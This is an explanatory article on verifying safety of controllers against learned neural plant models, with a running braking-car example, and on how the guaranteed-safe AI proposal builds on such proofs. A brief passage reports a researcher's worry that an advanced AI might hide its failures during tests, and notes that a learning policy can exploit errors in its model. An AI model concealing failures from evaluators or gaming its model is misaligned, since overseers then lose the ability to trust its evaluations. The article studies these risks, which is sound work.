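# Proving AI safety against learned world models: lessons from control systems verified with neural plant models

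## What it means to prove safety against a learned model

Control engineers call the physical system they want to control the plant, whether it is a car, a robot arm or a patient's glucose metabolism. The controller is the rule that reads measurements from the plant and chooses the next action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns such a rule by trial and error, call it a policy. Plant and controller together form a closed loop, in which the controller's action changes the state of the plant and the new state changes the controller's next action. Engineers usually establish that a closed loop is safe by testing it, and for critical systems some also prove it. To do this, they model the plant mathematically and show that the loop, starting from any permitted state, never enters a dangerous one.

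For many plants, nobody has equations good enough for such a proof. Engineers can instead train a neural network on recorded data to predict how the plant responds, and use this network, the surrogate, in place of the plant in the proof. A group of AI researchers has proposed a similar approach for AI systems in general, called guaranteed-safe AI. They want to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world, which will often be learned. In both cases, people who rely on the proof want the real car, patient or world to be safe, but the theorem is only about the model.

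### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall 40 m ahead, and its controller simply brakes fully. The plant is the car, including its brakes and tyres, and the road. Its state consists of the car's speed and its distance to the wall. The safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, requires that the distance never reach zero.

A car that starts at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate *a* stops after *v*²/2*a* metres. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s when it starts braking 40 m from a wall, and in the model it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 400/12 = 33.3 m, with 6.7 m to spare. That calculation is a complete proof of safety for the modelled car. But if the road is wet and the real car brakes at only 4.5 m/s², it needs 400/9 = 44.4 m to stop and hits the wall at a little over 6 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it only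 covers a car that brakes at 6 m/s².

Most plants have no formula like the one for stopping distance, so verification needs a more general method. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, write the plant as a rule for the next state, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)), where *x* is the state and *u* the action. Their controller is a neural network that computes *u* from the plant's measured output and a reference signal. Substituting the network for *u* in the rule gives the closed loop. The reachable set is all the states that this loop can enter within a given time from a set of starting states. The system is safe over that time if and only if the reachable set contains no state from the unsafe set. For the car in the model, the reachable set is a curve from 20 m/s at 40 m to standstill at 6.7 m, and it never touches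 distance zero.

For most classes of system, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, least of all with a neural network in the loop. Xiang and Johnson therefore compute a larger set that is sure to contain it. Their Lemma 1 states that if this larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. If the larger set does overlap the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from overestimation. In his tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) points out that this overestimation compounds, since the controller's bounded outputs at one step feed its inputs at the next. He lists bounds that become arbitrarily loose among the field's open problems.

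This kind of over-approximation guards against errors in the calculation, but not against errors in *f*. Xiang and Johnson take the plant's equations as given. If those equations assume that the car brakes at 6 m/s², even an error-free reachability analysis would also have certified the car that crashed as safe.

### Why engineers learn the plant

The motion of a car body follows from textbook physics, but its braking rate is much harder to derive because it depends on tyre wear, load, brake temperature and the road surface. Finding equations for all of these would take a research programme. Everett describes real environments as often dynamic, nonlinear, uncertain and high-dimensional, and he cites the hope that learning will make complicated systems easier to model. Engineers can train a surrogate without a theory of tyre friction, using recordings of speed, distance and brake pressure.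 Training fits a function that takes the current state and action and returns the next state. Engineers can also combine the two approaches by building physical constraints into the network, although Everett found no consensus on which parts to model and which to learn.

A surrogate can also simplify verification. At every step, Xiang and Johnson bound the outputs of the controller network, then propagate the resulting set through the plant's equations. When a network also represents the plant, tools that bound network outputs can handle both the controller and the plant.

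Everett lists drawbacks of neural networks in control that apply to surrogates in particular. Deep learning typically needs large amounts of data, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect, and networks can be over-confident in predictions that the data do not support. In the example of the car and the wall, few crashes will be recorded for training, so the data are thinnest around the states that the proof has to rule out, and the network can be over-confident there.

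A bad surrogate can look accurate. Suppose it predicts the car's state a tenth of a second ahead and has learned a braking rate of 6 m/s². It predicts that the speed will fall from 20 to 19.4 m/s, but the car on the wet road slows only to 19.55 m/s. The difference between the predicted and actual next state is the one-step error. Here it is 0.15 m/s, which could pass for sensor noise, but over the whole stop such errors add up, and the car travels 11 m farther than predicted.

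### What turns the theorem into a claim about the car

The engineers can fix this by assuming only that the braking rate lies between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². The car then stops within 400/13 = 30.8 m to 400/11 = 36.4 m, which leaves 3.6 m even in the worst case. The rate may vary within the interval during braking, because the car never travels further than it would under steady braking at 5.5 m/s². The proof now covers every car whose braking rate stays within the interval, but it still does not cover the car on the wet road, which brakes at only 4.5 m/s².

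With a surrogate in place of a single braking rate, the interval becomes an error set, written *W*: a set that the engineers assume to contain every one-step error. If *m* is the surrogate, the proof no longer says that the next state is *m*(*x*, *u*). It allows the next state to be *m*(*x*, *u*) plus any member of *W*, chosen afresh at each step and as unluckily as possible. The argument from model to world then has three lines:

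1. Every plant whose one-step errors relative to *m* always lie in *W* keeps the closed loop safe, from the given starting states and for the given time.
2. The real plant is one of those plants, and it begins in one of those starting states.
3. Therefore the real closed loop is safe for that time.

The verifier, the procedure that does the proving, establishes only the first line. The second is a premise about the world, which computation on the model cannot establish. It has to come from measurement, physical knowledge or both, and these justify it only for certain states and actions, called the valid region. For example, an interval that engineers measured on dry asphalt does not justify the premise on ice. The premise also includes the starting state. If the speedometer reads 1 m/s low, the car is doing 21 m/s, and at 5.5 m/s² it needs 40.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall even though its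 braking rate stayed within the interval.

A model is conservative when its predicted outcomes include everything the real system can do, and possibly more. It is optimistic when it predicts a safe outcome where the real system reaches an unsafe one, as the model with the single rate of 6 m/s² did on the wet road. Conservatism makes safety harder to prove. At 5 m/s² the car needs exactly 40 m to stop, so an interval wide enough to include the wet road yields no proof, and the engineers have to change the controller. If the car brakes from 50 m, safety can be proved even at 4.5 m/s², but the car will then brake earlier than necessary on every dry day.

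Even a sufficiently accurate surrogate does not make the premise unnecessary. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works on models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors at any stage from observation to feedback can propagate into unsafe decisions. In the car example, a model that predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s² when the true value is 5.1 is off by 0.9, but its verdict is still right because the real car stops after 39.2 m. A model that predicts 5.1 when the true value is 4.9 is off by only 0.2, but its verdict is wrong because the real car needs 40.8 m. Safety depends on the direction of the error and how close the system operates to its safety limit, and average accuracy over a test set measures neither.

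### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing AI safety on arguments of this form. The approaches it describes share three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Under Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on these three components. The definition also requires the world model to represent the AI's relevant effects and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

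That demand restates the second line of the argument about the car as a condition on the model. A world model that assumes a braking rate of 6 m/s² fails this condition, while one that assumes an interval meets it if the interval contains the car's actual braking rate. The qualification "if feasible" matters a good deal, because where nobody can build a conservative model, the certificate is again a true statement about a model whose relation to the world is uncertain, although the paper makes some further allowance for a model that turns out to be wrong.

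Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA, that the proposal needs a world model because a specification that mentions only the AI's inputs and outputs cannot express physical safety. Such a specification can require that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, but not that nobody comes to harm. For example, we can prove that the braking controller always commands full braking, but this is true whether the car stops in time or hits the wall.

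The proposal's advocates also think testing is inadequate. Dalrymple argues that evaluations which find no problem give very little confidence that none will emerge under other prompts, or when users combine a model with other software. He wants a bound on the probability of harm that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions, which is what a reachability proof provides for the car. The required strictness of this bound is less settled than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Dalrymple later extended the thesis beyond sound bounds to include estimates that are only sure to become correct in the limit, if their training includes adversarial examples.

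World models differ in how much assurance they give. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model from level 0 to level 5. The right-hand column below applies each level to the car.

| Level | World model | What it would be for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI | A driving network trained on recorded trips, with no statement anywhere of how the car brakes |
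| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural surrogate that predicts the next speed and distance |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by humans | A system that proposes braking equations and ranks the textbook friction law as plausible |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps built with machine help, that human experts audit in full | Equations for grip, load and brake wear that vehicle engineers have checked line by line |
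| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Limits on braking force that someone has derived from the physics of tyre and road |
| 5 | No particular model; the guarantee holds in all possible worlds | Out of reach for "never hits the wall", since some possible roads are sheet ice |

Level 0 falls outside the definition because it gives a verifier nothing to prove a theorem about. Level 1 is the interesting case because a neural surrogate on its own belongs there. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Nora Ammann called a model that humans can audit the "holy grail" and described three versions, which correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4: a model learned largely from data but compatible with the best scientific theories, a mathematical model whose parts different experts can check one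 at a time, and a sound abstraction of physics, which she thought feasible for things like tamper-proof hardware. None of the three is a bare black-box simulator. She added that one world model can combine several degrees of rigour, with more allowance for uncertainty in the less rigorous parts. Dalrymple is stricter. He holds that teams of humans must audit the model because it is the root of trust for the whole certificate, and that it must therefore be written in a language humans can understand.

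The scale ranks models by how well people can inspect and justify them, not by how conservative they are. The model "the car brakes at 6 m/s²" is completely transparent, but it is optimistic on a wet road. An audit helps because an expert who reads that model may ask about rain. An expert can't check an opaque surrogate this way, but the surrogate can still support a sound proof if it has a well-founded error set. Control engineers who verify against surrogates rely on such error sets, and at least one recent proposal would extend this approach to more general agents. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that refine a predictive model as they act and also build a symbolic abstraction for the verifier to use. It cites earlier results in which the abstraction's error can be measured.

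### Where the two problems part

The parts correspond closely. The AI system corresponds to the controller, its surroundings to the plant, and the world model to the surrogate together with its error set. The specification defines the unsafe states, and the verifier does what reachability analysis does for the car. One difference is the form of the result. Reachability analysis either proves that the unsafe states can't be reached or is inconclusive, whereas a guaranteed-safe AI system would often come with a bound on the probability of harm, and society would have to decide what bound to accept. If this were the only difference, the experience of control engineers would transfer with little loss, but three others are more fundamental.

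One of them is scale. Two numbers describe the state of the car. The applications Dalrymple suggests for early demonstrations, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials, are far larger but still have boundaries. No one can draw such boundaries in advance for a general assistant, and Ammann said the framework does not aim at a verifiably safe chatbot. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber agreed but added "not yet", and he hopes to start with infrastructure and software and expand from there. Commenters in an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' work disagreed about what that expansion would require. One argued that a useful world model would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI it is meant to check. Another replied that it only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, much as engineers can prove that a bridge withstands an earthquake without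 modelling the climate.

The system under test may also adapt. Unlike a fixed braking rule, a policy that learns inside a model is under constant pressure to score well there. If an error in the model makes a reckless manoeuvre look safe, training can find that error. Ammann also worried that an advanced AI might actively avoid showing its failures during tests. She expects powerful systems to push the world into conditions that nobody foresaw. In control terms, the controller's own success would then drive the plant out of the valid region.

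The last difference is that a car's braking model can be tested safely, while a plan that might start an epidemic cannot. An engineer who doubts the interval from 5.5 to 6.5 m/s² can take the car to an empty airfield, brake from 20 m/s on dry and wet asphalt, and measure the deceleration. The wet test would reveal the reading of 4.5 m/s², which is outside the interval, at little risk. Ammann's example is software that screens a substance for toxicity before anyone synthesises it, using models that deliberately overstate their uncertainty. She recognised that a very simple model could assign high uncertainty to every substance, so that the software would never approve a toxic substance but would also advise against making any of the others.

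## Carrying a bound on model error through the proof

A verifier that works with an error set must rule out a collision on every trajectory the errors could produce. There are infinitely many, so simulating them one by one can't cover them all. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) check all of these trajectories at once for a system in which one neural network predicts the plant's behavior and another controls the plant.

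### Model error as an opponent

The real plant obeys an equation *ṡ* = *f*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the state, *ṡ* its rate of change and *a* the action. Nobody knows *f*. Gupta and Hwang train a network *f̂* on recorded transitions and write the closed loop under a policy π as

*ṡ* = *f̂*(*s*, π(*s*)) + *d*, with *d* in *D*.

*D* serves the same purpose as the error set *W*, but it bounds errors in the rate of change instead of the next state. It is a box that allows an error of up to *dᵢ* in either direction for each state variable *i*. Gupta and Hwang estimate these limits from the network's errors on held-out data, and the proof assumes they hold.

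As with *W*, the proof must hold for the worst-case errors, so Gupta and Hwang assume an opponent who sees the current state and picks the most harmful *d* in the box.

For the check, Gupta and Hwang first compute the forward reachable tube, which is the reachable set up to a time *T* with the opponent's moves included. If this tube touches an obstacle, they then compute the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the opponent can drive the loop into the obstacle within time *T*. Engineers can remove these states from the starting set and still use the policy from the remaining states.

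Both tubes come from a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of differential equation that describes how the best achievable outcome changes with the state and the time left. For the backward tube, we pick a function *l*(*s*) that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe set, such as the distance to a wall. Let *V*(*s*, *t*) be the lowest value of *l* that the opponent can bring about between time *t* and time 0, starting from *s*. At time 0 there is no time left to act, so *V* = *l*. For earlier times, *V* solves

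∂*V*/∂*t* + min{0, ∇*V* · *f̂*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (|*p*₁|*d*₁ + … + |*pₙ*|*dₙ*)} = 0,

where *pᵢ* is the slope of *V* in the direction of state variable *i*. The product ∇*V* · *f̂* is the rate at which *V* would change if the network's prediction were exact. The bracket holds the most that the opponent can take away. No search over errors is necessary, because in a box the opponent's best move is always to push each variable to its limit in whichever direction lowers *V*. The minimum with zero ensures that a trajectory which has hit the obstacle doesn't count as safe once it moves on. The backward tube is the set of states where *V* at time −*T* is zero or less. (If the set is a goal that the policy should reach, the opponent tries to raise *V*, and the minus sign before the bracket becomes a plus.)

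The equation can be solved for the car from the previous section. Let *x* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, 6 m/s² the predicted braking rate and 0.5 m/s² the largest error. A faster car has less room, so the opponent always chooses the weakest braking, 5.5 m/s². If the car has enough time to stop, the solution is *V* = *x* − *v*²/11. At the predicted braking rate, *V* would rise by *v*/11 per second, but the opponent's choice reduces that rate by *v*/11, to zero. The backward tube therefore contains every state with *x* ≤ *v*²/11. At 40 m from the wall, it contains all speeds of 20.98 m/s or more, and every lower speed is a safe start.

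### Two simulated robots

Gupta and Hwang tested the method on a ground robot whose two state variables are its coordinates on the floor. The robot starts anywhere in a circle of radius 0.7 and has to pass two rectangular obstacles to reach a goal about 7.5 units away. They trained three models of its motion, on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples. On each model they trained three policies, for 100, 300 and 600 episodes. For *D* they took three standard deviations of the prediction error on either side.

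The forward tube touched the second obstacle for all nine policies, although their training had penalised collisions. Gupta and Hwang also computed the tubes for the true dynamics, which they knew because the robot was simulated, and got the same result for every policy. The backward tubes separated safe starts from unsafe ones. Compared with sampled trajectories of the true system, these results were most accurate for the model with the least data and showed small errors for most of the others. One policy had no safe start. More data and longer training did not consistently enlarge the safe part of the circle.

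The second test used a drone with three coordinates, which had to fly between two cylindrical obstacles. Its forward tube touched one of the obstacles. The backward tube marked fewer starting points as safe than the sampled trajectories did, so the method was conservative in this case.

These tests are good evidence that the method catches bad policies, but weaker evidence that it can certify good ones, because no policy passed for its whole starting set. The error sets were also small. For the least accurate ground model, three standard deviations come to about 0.003 per prediction, while the starting circle is 1.4 across. The software solves the equation with finite differences, and *D* doesn't cover the numerical error this introduces. Gupta and Hwang still call their tubes exact, because their technique can trace curved boundaries that other methods replace with polygons.

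### Writing the network as constraints

Another route is to write the surrogate's own arithmetic into the safety problem. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output *z* = max(*ẑ*, 0) for an input *ẑ*. Suppose we know that *ẑ* lies between −2 and 3. With a switch *b* that is either 0 or 1, the unit is equivalent to four inequalities:

*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *ẑ*, *z* ≤ 3*b*, *z* ≤ *ẑ* + 2(1 − *b*).

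The inequalities force *z* to be 0 if *b* = 0 and to equal *ẑ* if *b* = 1. A whole network can be written as a list of such inequalities, which standard solvers for mixed-integer programs (those with both continuous and whole-number variables) can search without approximation.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use this encoding in MIND-SIS, a method that builds a safe controller instead of checking a finished one. At every step, a solver looks for the action that brings a vehicle closest to its planned path, among those whose predicted next state is safe. A vehicle can be far from an obstacle and still be moving too fast to stop, so Wei and Liu use a formula, the safety index, that accounts for approach speed as well as distance. They tune it until every sampled state has some permitted action that keeps the vehicle safe, and they prove that with dense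 enough sampling and a margin, the same holds for the states in between.

In 100 random collision-avoidance tasks, the distance rule failed every time and the tuned index succeeded every time. However, Wei and Liu used the surrogate network itself as the vehicle to avoid a mismatch between model and plant, and they write that the chosen actions may be unsafe for the actual dynamics. The result is therefore a correct first line of the proof only when the model error is zero.

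The encoding is also slow. Each ReLU adds a switch, and in the worst case solving time grows exponentially with the number of switches. Wei and Liu needed 0.36 seconds per step for a small network and 1.2 seconds for a deeper one. In *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, Hu, Lan and Liu (2024) ran MIND-SIS on a network with four layers of 100 neurons. With one of their two objectives, it took 226 seconds per step, while their own method, BOND, took 0.21 seconds.

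BOND gains this speed by dropping the switch. In its simplest version, the unit above may output anything between max(*ẑ*, 0) and the straight line 0.6(*ẑ* + 2). At *ẑ* = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed unit allows up to 1.2. The surrogate therefore predicts a range of next states instead of a single one. In one demonstration, the solver picked a convenient next state from the range, the network produced a different one, and the vehicle hit the obstacle. Hu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the safety index to hold for the worst state in the range, which increased the time needed to tune the index from 4.6 hours to 19.4.

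This is very similar to Gupta and Hwang's opponent, but the range covers only the gap between the relaxed network and the original one. Hu and colleagues leave the gap between the network and the vehicle to future work. In principle, widening the range by a model-error set would cover both gaps. Hu and colleagues also estimate one of the bounds in their safety constraint by sampling, so the software gives a weaker assurance than the theory.

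*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the same trade-off for loops in which networks represent the controller, the plant or both. An exact encoding is possible, but researchers often use relaxations because computing power is limited. These relaxations are sound but, like Xiang and Johnson's over-approximation, sometimes inconclusive.

### Pushing sets through the loop

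Most verification tools for neural controllers move a whole set of states forward in time. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the common scheme, which Xiang and Johnson also follow. In every round, the tool bounds the controller's actions and then the states that the plant can reach under them. To include model error, the tool enlarges the set of reachable states by *W* after every round.

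Bounding the state and the control input separately can discard the relationship between them. Suppose the plant is *x*′ = *x* + *u*, where *x*′ is the next state, and the controller chooses *u* = −0.5*x*, so *x* halves at every step. A tool that uses only the bounds −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ *u* ≤ 0.5 has to allow for *x* = 1 together with *u* = 0.5, a pair the controller never produces. The tool's set of possible states grows to ±1.5 after one step and to about ±58 after ten, while the true state shrinks to about a thousandth of its initial size after ten steps.

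Wang and colleagues avoid much of this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the starting state, so the tool keeps track of which actions belong to which states. This makes the sets tighter but takes more computation.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used network verifier, allows the plant to be a learned network and computes guaranteed bounds on the states that the control loop can reach in one step. The most recent formulation, in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), includes a term for model error. It defines the next state as *x* + (*F*(*x*) + *B*·*u*(*x*) + ε)·Δ, where *F* describes the plant's own motion, *B* is the effect of the action, Δ is the length of the step, and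 ε is a perturbation that can take any value in a fixed set at each step. If engineers can show that this set contains the model's errors, the proof also holds for the real plant.

### Learned differential equations

Some surrogates predict how fast the state is changing at each instant instead of the next state, and a numerical solver then computes the state from this rate. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, built NNVODE, a tool that propagates sets of possible values through such models and through ordinary network layers between them. A controller network followed by a learned plant, repeated at every control step, is a chain of this kind.

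The case study is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Reachability analysis took 14.9 seconds with the original plant equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear learned model and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear one, so using a learned model can make verification much faster or much slower. The definition of the reachable set has no term for model error, so the guarantee covers only the learned model of the car.

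An earlier experiment with the same application shows why that matters. *NNV* (2020), which describes the toolbox that NNVODE extends, reports on a cruise controller trained with a linear plant model. The controller worked well on that model but was significantly less safe on a nonlinear version of the plant. The paper warns that a simulated plant never quite matches the real one.

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) close this gap for some surrogates. They compute a formal bound on the distance between a network and the dynamics it approximates, then treat that bound as a disturbance acting on the network, much as Gupta and Hwang treat *d*. The table also includes the method from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which divides the state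 space into small cells and records which cells the loop can reach from each one.

| Work | Plant in the proof | Model error in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Hwang | Neural network | Yes, any error in *D* at every instant |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | Neural network | Yes, a formal bound treated as a disturbance |
| Wei and Liu | Neural network | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Relaxed neural network | No, only the error of the relaxation |
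| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Neural differential equation | No |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Nonlinear equations | Yes, if the perturbation set contains it |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | Known equations | Yes, as a bounded disturbance |

All of these methods work on small systems. The computation needed to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Gupta and Hwang used systems with two and three, and report that their software has handled ten, which they consider enough for most physical systems. The vehicles in MIND-SIS and BOND have four state variables, and Wei and Liu expect the sampling to become slow above about ten. Wang and colleagues verified systems with up to twelve, using known equations for the plant. Akinwande and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scalability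 the central obstacle. They say the best existing solvers can't yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems, because exact encodings fail on large networks and the faster set-based methods are too imprecise.

### How one-step errors grow

The number of steps is a separate limit, and a short derivation shows what it depends on. Let *F* be one step of the real closed loop and *G* one step of the modelled one, and suppose they differ by at most δ when started from the same state. Let *L* be the Lipschitz constant of *F*, so one step of the real loop takes two states a distance *r* apart to states at most *Lr* apart.

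Start both loops in the same state. After *n* steps the real one is at *xₙ*, the model at *yₙ*, and the distance between them is *eₙ*. One step later,

*eₙ₊₁* = |*F*(*xₙ*) − *G*(*yₙ*)| ≤ |*F*(*xₙ*) − *F*(*yₙ*)| + |*F*(*yₙ*) − *G*(*yₙ*)| ≤ *L*·*eₙ* + δ.

The old error is multiplied by at most *L*, and the model adds at most δ. Since *e*₀ = 0, the bounds for the first steps are δ, then δ(1 + *L*), then δ(1 + *L* + *L*²), and in general

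*eₙ* ≤ δ(*Lⁿ* − 1)/(*L* − 1),

or simply *n*δ if *L* = 1. With δ = 0.01, this gives:

| *L* | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

After ten steps, the bounds for the three loops are still similar, and a moderately accurate model is enough for any of them. After fifty steps, the bound for *L* = 1.1 is more than a hundred times the bound for *L* = 0.9. A better model helps little at *L* = 1.1, where reducing the one-step error tenfold allows only about 24 more steps before the bound reaches the same size.

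*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a bound of this type for models that predict probabilities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this bound as the reason many practical methods run their models for only a few steps at a time. The 2018 theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions, so *L* depends only on the plant, whereas in a closed loop the controller can also change *L*.

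For example, if the actions are fixed in advance, deviations in the plant *x*′ = 1.1*x* + *u* grow by 10% per step. With the controller *u* = −0.2*x*, the loop becomes *x*′ = 0.9*x* and deviations shrink. If the one-step error is 0.01 in both cases, feedback reduces the bound after fifty steps from 11.6 to 0.10. The braking car's controller, by contrast, brakes fully at every speed, so it doesn't correct the speed errors on the wet road, which reach 5 m/s by the time the model predicts that the car has stopped.

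*Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) proves a similar result for a more elaborate controller, in which networks learn to cancel the plant's nonlinearity and a linear feedback law with stabilising gains controls the resulting system. If the modelling error is bounded, so is the tracking error, and if the model is exact, the disturbance from modelling error vanishes. A safety proof needs a numerical bound on the modelling error, though, because even a very inaccurate model has bounded error on a closed and bounded region if the model and the plant are both continuous.

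When *L* is below 1, a proof can hold without a time limit. Suppose the modelled loop has a resting point. From any state within a distance *r* of that point, one real step ends within *Lr* + δ of it. This distance is at most *r* if *r* is at least δ/(1 − *L*), which is 0.1 in the example. Every step that starts within *r* of the resting point then ends within *r* of it, so checking a single step proves safety for as long as the error bound holds. The safety index in MIND-SIS serves the same purpose, but without the allowance δ for model error.

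When no such region is available, the proof has to follow the loop step by step. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for 40 one-second steps in a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention GoTube, a tool that covers longer time spans than most, but its bounds hold only with a stated probability.

The derivation applies the bound δ at *yₙ*, the state that the model predicts, so at every step this state has to lie in the region where δ is known to hold. If it leaves that region, the formula still produces a number, but the derivation no longer supports it.

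### When the error set is too large

A cautious engineer might choose a very large error set so that the proof covers almost any plant, but the verifier would then reject nearly every controller.

Julian and Kochenderfer measured this effect on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The controller pushes left or right with strength 1, and a disturbance changes each push by up to *w*. The verifier could prove that the car always gets out for *w* up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with the disturbance always working against the engine, the car got out for every *w* below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the controller appears to work, but the verifier could not prove that it does. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of this gap to the size of their cells. Smaller cells would narrow it, but the grid already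 had 341,523 of them for a system with only two state variables.

Gupta and Hwang's *D* also makes the proof too cautious because it is a single box for all states. If the model predicts badly in one region of the state space, the opponent may use errors of that size everywhere. The opponent may also change the error from one instant to the next, while many real errors persist. For example, a badly calibrated wheel always pulls a robot to the same side, but the proof must also cover a robot that drifts to whichever side is most harmful at each moment.

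For the aircraft system, the verifier proved that two aircraft never come dangerously close if the pilot responds to an instruction to climb or descend by accelerating at between a quarter and a third of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. When Julian and Kochenderfer raised the upper limit to only half of *g*, the reachable set overlapped the collision zone, so the result was inconclusive.

A rejection can also reveal a real fault. The proof failed again when the pilot could take up to three seconds to react, and this time Julian and Kochenderfer could trace how a collision would happen. A pilot below the other aircraft is told to descend but is still climbing. Once the pilot is above the other aircraft, the system tells the pilot to climb, just as the pilot starts to follow the earlier instruction and descends again. This can repeat until the aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer kept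 the three-second delay in the error set and changed the controller so that it could reverse its instruction only once, and the proof then succeeded.

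## How bounds on model error are obtained, and where they hold

Every proof in the previous section takes the error set as given. When a neural network models the plant, engineers have to estimate that set from recordings, which cover only some of the states the plant can enter. Each estimation method makes an assumption about the other states, and the proof holds only where that assumption does.

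### Confidence limits from held-out data

The simplest method, which Gupta and Hwang use to obtain *D*, allows each state variable an error of up to three standard deviations (3σ) of the network's errors on held-out data. For the ground robot's first coordinate, σ fell from 0.00114 with 300 samples to 0.00031 with 1,000.

If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations. If the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 8/9 of them do, or about 89%. But the proof needs every error to stay in the box. Even with independent normal errors, the probability of that over 100 predictions of two coordinates is 0.9973²⁰⁰, or about 58%. An error outside the box may not cause a collision, but the theorem doesn't cover the run in which it occurs.

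A box of three standard deviations around zero also fails when the model has a constant bias. If a surrogate always overestimates the car's braking rate by exactly 0.5 m/s², the errors don't vary, so σ is zero and the box leaves out the real car.

The most important assumption is that a single box bounds the model error at every state. Gupta and Hwang acknowledge that biased sampling can make the network inaccurate, but they treat error estimation as a separate problem and use an existing technique for it. They also assume only that adding some *d* from the box brings the network closer to the true dynamics at each state, but the proof requires that some *d* in the box eliminate the difference entirely.

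### Lipschitz bounds and the valid region

To bound the error at a state that nobody has measured, engineers need to know how fast the error can change between measurements. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, build a valid region from this idea. Let *f* be the true rule for the next state, *g* the learned one, and *K* the Lipschitz constant of their difference, so that moving a distance *r* changes the error by at most *Kr*. For any state and action, the error is then at most

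*K* · (distance to a training point) + (error at that training point).

Let *b* be the largest distance from any point in a region to the nearest training point, and let *e* be the largest error at a training point. The error anywhere in the region is then at most ε = *Kb* + *e*.

For the car, suppose engineers have measured the braking rate at intervals of 2 m/s from 0 to 20 m/s, so every speed in this range is within 1 m/s of a test. If the surrogate was never off by more than 0.2 m/s² in the tests, and its error changes by at most *K* = 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of speed, then the error is at most 0.3 m/s² throughout this range. At 30 m/s the same formula gives a bound of 1.2 m/s², which holds only if *K* is still correct above 20 m/s, where nobody has tested it.

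Knuth and colleagues define the region as a union of balls around the training points, after discarding points where the model fits unusually badly. The real state can land up to ε away from the predicted one, so the planner has to keep the predicted state at least ε inside the region's edge.

Since *f* is unknown, *K* is unknown too. Knuth and colleagues draw many pairs of sample points, divide the difference in error by the distance between the points, and keep the largest result. They repeat this to get a set of maxima. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three known shapes as the number of pairs grows. If it approaches the one with a finite upper end, that end is *K*. They fit this shape, test the fit, and add a margin so that the estimate is at least *K* with a chosen probability ρ. The guarantee needs three constants of this kind, so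 it holds with probability ρ³, which is 93% for the ρ of 0.975 used in the experiments. This probability applies once, to the constants, and if they are right, the guarantee covers every run, however long.

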